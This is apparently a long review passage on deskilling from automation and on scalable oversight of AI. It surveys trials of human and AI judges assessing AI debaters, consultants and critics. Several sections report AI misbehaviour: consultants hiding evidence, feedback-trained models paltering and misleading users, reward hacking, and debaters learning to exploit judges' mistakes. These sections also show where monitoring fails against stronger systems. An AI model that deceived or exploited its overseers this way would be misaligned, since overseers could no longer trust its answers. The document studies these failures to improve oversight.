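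Airline pilots still fly, but automation does much of the work. Casner and colleagues had 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, fly a simulator with different systems switched off. Only two said they at least sometimes practiced with all the usual aids to hand-flying turned off, and none practiced navigating by the older radio method.

The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. On arrival, they went off course on 1 of 48 assignments without aids and on none with the autopilot on. When they broke off a landing, a busier maneuver, they strayed from the assigned speed more often with some aids on (12 of 32 assignments) than with none (2 of 32).

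The pilots did worse at navigating without the flight computer. All but one could tune the radio equipment and fly to the station, so they hadn't forgotten how to operate it. But three descended below the minimum altitude on the chart, and six failed to fly the published heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers recorded.

Flying and navigating are production, but the study also included a kind of evaluation. The researchers made instruments give false readings and, without telling the pilots, disabled the system that normally warns about this. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing listed.

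| | Slow altimeter | Wrong heading | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Identified the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but fewer worked out what it was, much like the students who rejected flawed proofs without finding the flaw. Many pilots followed the false reading anyway. All 5 pilots who didn't check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude, but so did 7 of the 11 who checked them.

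Casner and colleagues conclude that thinking skills fade more easily than hand-eye skills. But they tested each pilot only once, so they inferred the loss from the pilots' reports of good early training. Three of the 16 pilots did not report much early training in puzzling instrument readings, so they may never have been good at interpreting them. Pilots who said they practiced such problems in their regular retraining did no better than the rest.

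Inattention is another possible explanation. Casner and colleagues asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). They suggest that these pilots may also have stopped following the flight when automation was on, and so lost their skill. But a wandering mind can cause errors without any loss of skill. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

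### Endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as she looks. The usual measure of her performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) examined without AI in the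 three months after. The true drop could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove it.

This result is about production, since the doctors were searching for adenomas themselves. It doesn't show whether they became worse at evaluation, which here would mean deciding whether a spot the AI marked was an adenoma.

Other things changed when the AI arrived. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how much they find.

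The later examinations done with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these patients, down from the earlier 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the rate by about 8 percentage points. So something seems to have lowered detection in the later period even when doctors had AI's help. Deskilling could explain this, but a change in the patients could too.

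The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which is well within the margin of error. The centers that started with the highest rates fell the most, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

Even if AI did cause the drop, three months seems too short for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues similarly argue that these doctors' skills were unlikely to change in that time for reasons other than AI. They attribute the drop to doctors getting used to AI and becoming less motivated, less focused and less responsible without it. That describes a change in attention, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their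 eyes less when using AI in colonoscopy, and another in which doctors reading mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected AI support.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, distinguish between deferring to a wrong suggestion and what they call skill reallocation, in which a doctor practices a task less because a tool does it reliably and gives more attention to other tasks. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool fails or misleads them. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and colleagues say that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

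A longer study found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed colonoscopies from 2021 to 2023 at a single center where half of the examination units had AI. The analysis covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was installed kept improving in the examinations they did without it, and the others neither improved nor declined.

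The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system. The study also had no group of doctors who never used AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have improved more without it. Because half the rooms had no AI, the doctors kept practicing unaided, as the Polish doctors did on days when the system was off. So neither study tests what happens when a machine takes over a task completely.

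The same data can be read less favorably. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Okumura study, points out that doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in examinations without AI. It suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, the harm occurs while the tool is on, and a test of unaided skill wouldn't detect it.

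### Programmers who never learned

Researchers can more easily test whether AI keeps people from learning a skill, because they can randomly choose who learns with it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. All could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request.

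Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It tested debugging (finding and explaining errors), code reading (working out what code does) and understanding of the library's concepts, but not writing code. Shen and Tamkin chose the three skills partly because people need them to supervise AI-written code. So unlike the colonoscopy studies, this one measures something close to evaluation.

The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). Shen and Tamkin also report the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, although with 52 people the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. Everyone with AI finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time. The AI group therefore delivered more working code but was less able to check that kind of code.

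The gap was largest for debugging, smaller for concepts and smallest for code reading. Both groups read code during the tasks, but the typical person without AI ran into three errors, while the typical person with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think people learned to debug by fixing their own mistakes. They hadn't planned to break the results down by skill, so this is weaker evidence than the overall result. If the pattern is real, using AI may leave people able to follow code but not to find what is wrong with it.

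People in the AI group used the assistant in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of them into six patterns by watching recordings of their screens:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
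| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

People who left the checking to the AI scored lowest, below those who had it write their code. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own way of working, so those who struggled most may have asked for the most help with errors. The two people at the top did very well even though the AI wrote their code, which suggests that people can learn to judge work they didn't produce if they make an effort to understand it.

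The experiment lasted about an hour and covered one library, Trio, which the participants had no reason to learn beyond the study. They were instructed to work as fast as they could. The result shows that AI can prevent people from learning to check a new kind of work, but not that experienced programmers lose the ability to check work they already understand.

### Effects on later work without AI

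Other experiments find that even brief help affects what people do afterwards. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved their results while they had it, but once it was removed they did worse and were more likely to give up. These tasks mostly test how well people produce answers, but giving up early could also harm judging, because the students who took the Argument Judgement Test spent longer on fallacious arguments when they correctly rejected them.

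In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in several phases and could request AI help in the middle one. Those who requested help went on to solve 3.42 puzzles a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who didn't. People chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have been more likely to do so.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge news items alone, discuss the same items with a chatbot, and then judge new items alone. According to a summary in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), the chatbot improved people's judgments while they used it, but they didn't get measurably better at judging alone over four weeks, and their accuracy on the new items declined. The study had no group that never used the chatbot, so it isn't clear whether the chatbot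 caused this decline or people just got tired of the task.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) comes closest to tracking how well the same people produce and evaluate answers over time. It surveyed participants in three waves about their confidence in solving problems themselves and in verifying AI's answers. On difficult problems, both kinds of confidence had fallen substantially by the third wave, when participants consulted AI on 74% of such problems. The study interprets this as a loss of skill, but people may have become less confident because they had learned how often they were wrong. Confidence is also an unreliable measure of ability, as shown by the students who ranked themselves far too high on grammar.

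### Judging without practice

Many coaches, editors and critics seem to judge work well without currently doing it, but this is weaker evidence than it appears that good judgement doesn't depend on doing the work. Many coaches used to play and many editors used to write, so they learned the skill before they stopped using it. A coach also sees whether the team wins, and this feedback may keep her judgement accurate. A critic may have an excellent reputation even though nobody has measured her accuracy.

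Coaches may also lack only the physical side of the skill, as Kruger and Dunning pointed out, while checking an AI's argument depends entirely on thinking. In Casner and colleagues' study of pilots, the thinking skills were weaker. The mathematicians in Weber's study, who judged proofs well outside their own specialties, are a better example, though they were still doing mathematics every day.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans go further and claim that people can acquire an expert's understanding of a field without being able to do the work. They call this interactional expertise and say that people get it by talking with experts for a long time. Collins had spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists without doing any of their research. In a 2006 test, he and one of these physicists answered the same seven questions about the field, and nine other researchers tried to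 tell which answers came from the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

Collins and Evans call such tests imitation games. In other games, color-blind people pretended to see colors normally, and people without perfect pitch pretended to have it. The color-blind people were much harder to identify. This fits the theory, because they had spent their lives among people who talk about color, while few people hear much talk about perfect pitch.

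These tests show that people can talk like experts about something they can't do, but not that they can find a flaw in an expert's argument. Checking a physicist's calculation could take quite different skills from sounding like a physicist. Answering a question in an imitation game is itself a kind of production, and the game has no equivalent of a hit rate or a false-alarm rate.

Even if interactional expertise includes good judgment, it takes years to acquire, so it wouldn't help a layperson who has twenty minutes to read a debate. Acquiring it also requires a community of practicing experts to learn from. If AI took over a field completely, newcomers would have only the AI to talk to, so they would learn from it the standards they used to judge it.

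### How to trace a decline

None of these studies shows how judgement changes as people lose the skill to do the work themselves. Casner and colleagues tested pilots once, and Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years, but measured only how well they searched. The 1971 experiment suggests that some skills fade much sooner than others, but a test before and after a single break can't show whether the decline was steady or sudden. A sudden decline, which the threshold hypothesis might suggest, would not show up in people who have lost only a little skill.

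Researchers could trace the decline by randomly assigning people who already do a task well either to keep doing it or to supervise an AI that does it. Every few months, both groups would do the task without AI. They would also judge work by other people and AI systems, half of it sound and half unsound, and explain what was wrong with anything they rejected. Warning half of each group that errors were likely would help separate lost skill from inattention. A similar experiment with beginners would show what happens to people who never learn the task. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* likewise argues that researchers need separate comparisons for immediate correction, transfer to new claims and change over time.

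Such a study would need many participants, because individual scores are imprecise and averaging over people reduces the error. If someone with a d′ of 1 judges 20 sound and 20 unsound arguments, their measured d′ could easily be off by 0.8. With 50 people in each group, testing everyone on 40 arguments at the start and again at the end would reliably detect a difference in d′ of about 0.33 between the groups, but only if people's real skills changed by similar amounts within each group. Prospective trials have begun in medicine. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites one by Pedersen and colleagues on learning and deskilling among endoscopists with different levels of experience.

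## Trials in which people judge AI debaters and critics

Researchers have also tested oversight methods directly, by having people judge answers that AI systems defend or criticize. The results are mixed, and they depend on what the judges lacked. Debate has helped most when the debaters could quote facts that the judge hadn't seen. When judges didn't know enough about the subject to evaluate the answers, the methods tried so far have mostly helped little or not at all.

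Many of these trials compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%.

### Judges who could not see the text

The first trials used questions about short stories that the judge hadn't read. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one or two turns. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that these debates did not make judges more accurate.

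*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported a better result. Human debaters who had access to the story argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a consultant. The debaters were good at arguing. Julian Michael, one of the researchers, says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that they had hired half of New York University's debate team.

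In the debates, 46% of the judges' errors came from a mistake by the honest debater, which a more skilled debater might avoid. In consultancy, 52% came from the consultant hiding the relevant evidence, which a more skilled consultant would presumably do better.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters, and human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often, as Recchia and colleagues note. Michael warns that the AI judge in this comparison was too easy to exploit, since it believed the consultant about 90% of the time. His team later trained a better-calibrated judge and still found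 that stronger debaters made it more accurate.

### How much of the gain comes from hearing both sides

Consultancy is a fairly easy baseline for debate to beat. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out that a judge in a debate always hears the case for the right answer, while a judge in consultancy hears it only half the time.

Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much this matters. A judge who is right about 74% of single arguments, with no leaning toward accepting or rejecting, has a d′ of 1.29. Suppose she now sees two independent arguments, one for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, and picks the one that seems stronger. She will be right with probability

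Φ(d′ / √2) = Φ(0.91) = 82%

where Φ reverses z and turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. The judges in the 2023 debates scored 84%. So most of debate's advantage over consultancy could come from having two arguments to compare, even if the debaters never exposed each other's mistakes.

Sudhir and colleagues also object to evaluating a method by the judge's accuracy, since a judge who believed everything a mostly truthful model told her would look like an excellent overseer. They propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than by lying. If a judge gives a truthful AI's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying AI's answer a probability of 0.6, truth has an advantage of log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. In a small experiment on school mathematics with a model as judge, truth's advantage was largest under debate, and it was smaller under consultancy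 than when the judge heard no argument.

### Why these debates say little about a skill gap

These debates tested only a gap in information between debaters and judges. Given the story and enough time, the judges could have found the answer and argued for it themselves. The debate only had to bring the right passage to their attention. Quotations were certified as genuine, so a dishonest debater couldn't invent one.

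*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than evaluating it better. But a quotation can't show a layperson whether one line of an advanced proof follows from another.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found something similar in 2024, when they tested debate with weaker models judging stronger ones on a wide range of tasks. When the debaters knew nothing that the judge didn't, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer directly.

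### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues studied claims people already had opinions about. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge claims such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block airborne particles less well than surgical ones. Each judge gave an answer, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again. Judges could ask questions during the rounds. The study included 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

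Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Judges with mainstream views and judges with skeptical views both gained about 7 percentage points from debate.

The consultancy sessions show how easily one adviser could lead people astray:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 90% |
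| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 19% |

When a consultant argued against a right answer, half of the judges gave it up, but in the puzzle experiments of Trouche and colleagues, people who had solved the problem almost never did. Someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents can check her answer again, but someone who merely believes a true claim about masks has no comparable way to check it.

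Overall, judges accepted the consultant's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. This gives a d′ of about 0.67, close to the figures for logic puzzles and syllogisms. By the same calculation as before, a judge comparing two such arguments would be right about 68% of the time. Here too, the 70.1% accuracy for debate is close to what we would expect from hearing both sides. The estimate is rough because judges also relied on what they already believed.

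Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. The Brier score averages the squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong), so lower is better. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after debates (0.231) and considerably worse after consultancy (0.335).

This trial combines both kinds of gap. The AI systems had scientific sources that the judges had not seen. Some judges could probably have made the argument if given those sources, but others might not have known how to weigh one medical study against another.

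### Unfamiliar science and technology

Carro and colleagues ran a larger trial in 2026, with 507 people in five groups and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, as debater and consultant. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten developments that most people know little about. One topic was supersonic aircraft. American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market, but a person who thinks such aircraft never existed is likely to believe that the policy concerned exploratory research.

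The researchers chose participants so that about half of each group began with the wrong general idea. Each participant picked a statement, read a short debate or questioned a consultant, and then picked again. One group instead answered a new question on the same topic after the debate, to test whether what they had learned carried over.

| Group | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41% | 58% |
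| Debate, then a new question on the topic | 51% | 58% |
| Debate, before discussing it with other people | 52% | 63% |
| Debate, before discussing it with two AI systems | 50% | 54% |
| Consultancy | 51% | 49% |

Carro and colleagues emphasize the first row, where the improvement was statistically significant. But that group's initial accuracy was unusually low. Guessing again would have been expected to raise it to about 50%, and the group's final score is not reliably above chance. It is safer to combine the three debate groups that answered the same question twice. Their combined accuracy, calculated with group sizes inferred from the percentages, rose from about 48% to 59%, which is clearly better than chance but means the judges still chose the false statement about four times in ten.

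Discussion did not further improve accuracy, which was 63% before people talked to each other and 62% afterwards. People who know little about supersonic aircraft may have no way to recognize a correct argument, unlike the groups that solved reasoning puzzles together.

Judges' confidence was more useful. In the debate and discussion groups, 75% of judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right, compared with 61% of all judges in those groups. But only 28% of judgments reached that level of confidence, so developers who kept only those would lose most of their data.

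Like the story debates, this trial partly tested how people judge arguments when they lack the facts, since anyone could argue that supersonic airliners existed after reading a short article about them. But it had no certified quotations, so judges had to decide which debater's facts to believe. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

### Law, surgery and an invented language

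Recchia and colleagues came closer to testing a skill gap. Their questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language with a grammar based on logic. Each question had two possible answers.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed such questions with GPT-3.5. The people who talked to the model were right 69% of the time, worse than the 75% the model scored alone. Another group also saw a one-turn debate, in which the model argued for both answers, and was right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

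The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked on 48 questions. For each one, they stated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

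After twenty minutes of research with the whole web available, people with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Neither group was more accurate than if they had agreed with the model every time, which would have given 75%.

The research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so they picked up some signs of error. But many took the lack of a contradiction as confirmation. One participant who accepted a wrong answer explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". A layperson who searches for a legal rule may easily find the rule but not know about the exception that decides the case.

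The list might have worked better with more helpful questions. For the problems the model got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggested questions likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues used open consultancy, in which the AI chooses its own answer. This is a harder standard to beat than a consultant that must argue for the wrong answer half the time, because a capable model will usually be right. They knew of no published trial in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant. The trials by Rahman and Carro are not exceptions, since both assigned the consultant its answer.

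### AI help with checking facts and code

Other trials gave human judges an AI critic. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual human reviewers, but that people working with it did no better than the critic alone. The critic also sometimes reported problems that weren't there, which the human reviewer had to recognize.

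Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that combining human raters with an AI fact-checker was more accurate than using either alone. The raters checked 1,918 sentences from AI answers for factual accuracy. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of raters 80.6%, and the fact-checker 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, the raters' vote was right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker only 60.5%. Using the raters' vote for those sentences and the fact-checker for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

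Giving the raters AI help on the uncertain sentences raised this to 91.3%, but only one kind of help did so. When raters saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. Showing them only the search results and passages it had found helped them when the AI was right and didn't make them do worse when it was wrong. As raters gained practice, even the passages stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help did harm.

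This is the most encouraging trial with people, because the combination did better than deferring to the AI. But the raters could look things up, so they were limited mostly by a lack of facts and time. The method also depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. If the AI were confidently wrong, or deliberately overstated its confidence, its errors would not reach the human raters.

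Explanations did not help programmers either. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied assertions, which are lines of code that test whether a program's result meets some condition. One function in the study returned the items that two lists have in common, without duplicates. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returned a single 1. A faulty assertion required two 1s, because it kept duplicates, and would have reported an error.

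The 86 programmers recognized 74% of correct assertions as correct but only 49% of incorrect ones as incorrect. Their d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was about 0.6, and they were equally confident about both. Adding a comment that explained the assertion in ordinary language made no overall difference. Inaccurate or incomplete comments led to worse judgments than accurate ones, and made the programmers more confident than having no comment.

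The functions were short, and many of these programmers could presumably have written a correct assertion themselves, so a lack of skill may not explain why they did badly. They may have erred for the same reason as students who overlooked a missing step in a proof. In a follow-up study, ten programmers thought aloud as they worked. They often compared the assertion with the written description of the function piece by piece, but an assertion can match every phrase of the description and still fail on an unusual input.

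Experts also face critiques outside their specialty. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature and related journals. One scientist wrote of a criticism, "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable." The comment is only an anecdote, but it shows how someone can approve a critique they have no means of checking.

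### Rejecting an answer without finding its flaw

The trials described so far mostly counted how often judges reached the right verdict. Researchers can use *FindTheFlaws*, a collection by Recchia and colleagues, to compare this with how often judges named the actual flaw.

Experts who sorted sentences from legal arguments into correct and flawed ones had an F1 score of 0.91, but named the error in only 59% of the flawed sentences. Programmers who judged arguments about code scored 0.89 and correctly explained the flaw in 60% of cases. The gap was smaller in surgery, where three clinicians, judged by their majority view, scored 0.94 and identified 85% of the errors, although this result is based on only 39 flawed sentences.

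As reported earlier, the figure for programmers fell to 26% when the argument reached the right verdict for faulty reasons. Recchia and colleagues suggest that flaws are easier to find in an argument whose conclusion is wrong. A judge who can see that the conclusion is wrong knows the argument has a flaw and keeps looking for it. She has less reason to look when the conclusion is right or when she can't tell whether it is, which is always the case when she oversees an AI on questions she can't answer.

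### Training on people's approval

An AI's persuasiveness may also come from its training. Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers after a model was trained on approval, but Chandna and colleagues found faults in the set-up that make this result less secure. No one seems to have published a repeat of the human part of the study with newer models.

In the same study, Wen and colleagues also trained models to give correct answers, with no reward for being convincing. The answers became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, evaluators found the explanations unconvincing and often chose "unsure". If approval depends more on the explanation than on the answer, a developer who trains on approval will mostly get better explanations.

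The closest follow-up is *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which measured empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). After models were trained on feedback, more than 80% of their responses received the top satisfaction rating, 48% more than before. All four kinds of misleading language became more common in a test where an AI assistant advised shoppers. This supports the general worry, but an evaluator can be satisfied without having accepted a false answer.

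*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that debate can give a better training signal, according to Carro and colleagues. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the developers intended, and RLAIF is training on feedback from an AI instead of a person. The judge was an AI, so the result doesn't show whether human judges would give an equally good signal.

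### Checking a critique or taking it on trust

Trials with AI judges can show what a judge does with a critic's objection, which the human trials leave open. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model solved a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Nothing was hidden from the judge. The comparison was open consultancy, where the judge heard only the model that had produced the solution.

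The researchers measured success by macro-F1, which averages a judge's scores on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who accepts everything does badly. They also read samples of the judges' reasoning and recorded how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Judge (task) | Problems the judge could solve | Gain from debate, in points | Checked without a critic | Checked with a critic |
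|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 65% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (logic) | 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B (code) | 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B (code) | 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three judges, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong solutions. It didn't help the last two, which checked less often when a critic was present and tended to summarize what the critic had said. These two judges also had little to gain from their critics, which were no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones. With simpler instructions, the gain for Qwen3.5-35B fell to 7.3 points.

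*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes one case of each kind. In the first, a program had to construct a tree (a branching network of points) whose branches had a given total size. The judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. The critic then pointed out that a tree with n points must have a total of at least 2n − 1, so a total of 3 is impossible for three points. The judge worked through that case, found that the minimum was 5, and rejected the program.

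In the second case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n was 0. The judge drew up a table of checks, in which it wrongly wrote that the program treated 0 as a special case, and dismissed the decisive objection with high confidence.

The second row of the table is the most interesting for the question of judging what one can't produce. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only about one in eight of the logic problems, yet it gained as much from a critic as did a judge that could solve most of its own problems. A solver has to discover the rule that turns one colored grid into another, while a critic can point to a square where the proposed rule fails, and seeing that failure is much easier than finding the right rule.

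The critic's first message produced the whole gain, and further rounds of argument made no difference. The judges that benefited ended up almost exactly as accurate as their critics. This worked because the critics could choose their side and mostly made honest mistakes. A critic that deliberately argued against a good solution might be just as influential.

### Evidence on the threshold hypothesis

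Irving and Askell's threshold hypothesis predicts that debate will help judges above some level of ability and make weaker judges' errors worse. To test this, researchers would need to show the same debates, between debaters trained to win, to judges of very different ability. Rahman and colleagues grouped people by opinion, and Carro and colleagues grouped them by opinion and confidence, so neither comparison shows what happens as ability falls.

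Debate raised the average accuracy of human judges in both trials, so neither gives any sign that people in general lack the ability needed to benefit from short factual debates. The obfuscated arguments that OpenAI's debaters could construct about physics suggest that this may not hold for long chains of reasoning.

Results with AI judges offer some support for a threshold. In Carro and colleagues' study, reading a debate lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72% to 48%, and raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, a much stronger one, from 85% to 90%. But the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, which is far more capable than Gemma, fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. The human judges improved, even though they presumably knew less about the topics than any of these models.

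Elasky and colleagues say in their summary that debate helped judges above a threshold of capability. They are more cautious in the body of the paper, since they tested only five pairs of models. On the programming problems, the judge that benefited was the best programmer of the three. But the two judges that benefited on logic problems could solve far fewer of those problems than the two that did not benefit on programming could solve of theirs. If there is a threshold, it may depend less on whether a judge can solve the problem than on whether the judge can and will check a specific objection. The hypothesis also predicts that debate should make weaker judges worse, but it did not in this study.

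How far the debaters are ahead of the judge also matters. Engels and colleagues found that oversight fails more often against stronger systems in four games, including debate, Mafia (a party game in which a few players secretly work against the rest) and a game about hidden flaws in code. They rated players by their wins and losses, as in chess. For a given difference in rating, the overseer had the best chance of success in debate.

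The decline in debate's success seems to conflict with Khan and colleagues' finding that judges became more accurate as debaters improved. The tasks may explain the difference, because better debaters in the story experiments could find better quotations, which the judge could always read. Recchia and colleagues warn that the trend may not hold on harder problems if debaters come to rely on reasoning they can't fully put into words.

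The human trials also did not test debaters trained to win against human judges, although the hypothesis is about the pressure that such training creates. Rahman and Carro told existing models to argue for a given side. When Wells and colleagues trained debaters in 2026 with a weaker model as the judge, accuracy in mathematics improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

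## Attempts to make weak judges better

Most of the judges in the trials with AI debaters worked alone and had little training in judging. Researchers have tried to get better verdicts by teaching judges, by giving each of them less to check, and by combining their verdicts with other people's or an AI's. Some of these methods might give a judge a skill she lacks, or make that skill unnecessary. Others may only get her to use skills she already has, which helps a careless student but not a layperson reading research mathematics.

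### Teaching readers to explain each step

Inglis and Alcock suspected that students notice the gaps in a proof but put too little effort into filling them. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis tested a remedy that takes 15 to 20 minutes. Students are instructed to find the main idea in each line of a proof and explain the line using earlier lines or what they already know. They see an example and practice on one proof, without feedback.

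In the first experiment, half of 76 mathematics undergraduates, chosen at random, did the training while the rest read about the history of right-angled triangles. Everyone then studied a proof that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, commented on it line by line, and answered questions about it. The trained students averaged 18.2 points out of 28 and the others 14.2. This difference of 0.95 standard deviations puts the average trained student ahead of about 83% of untrained ones. Trained students also supplied more of the missing warrants, giving about twice as many explanations that drew on a definition or theorem not written in the proof (6.0 against 3.2).

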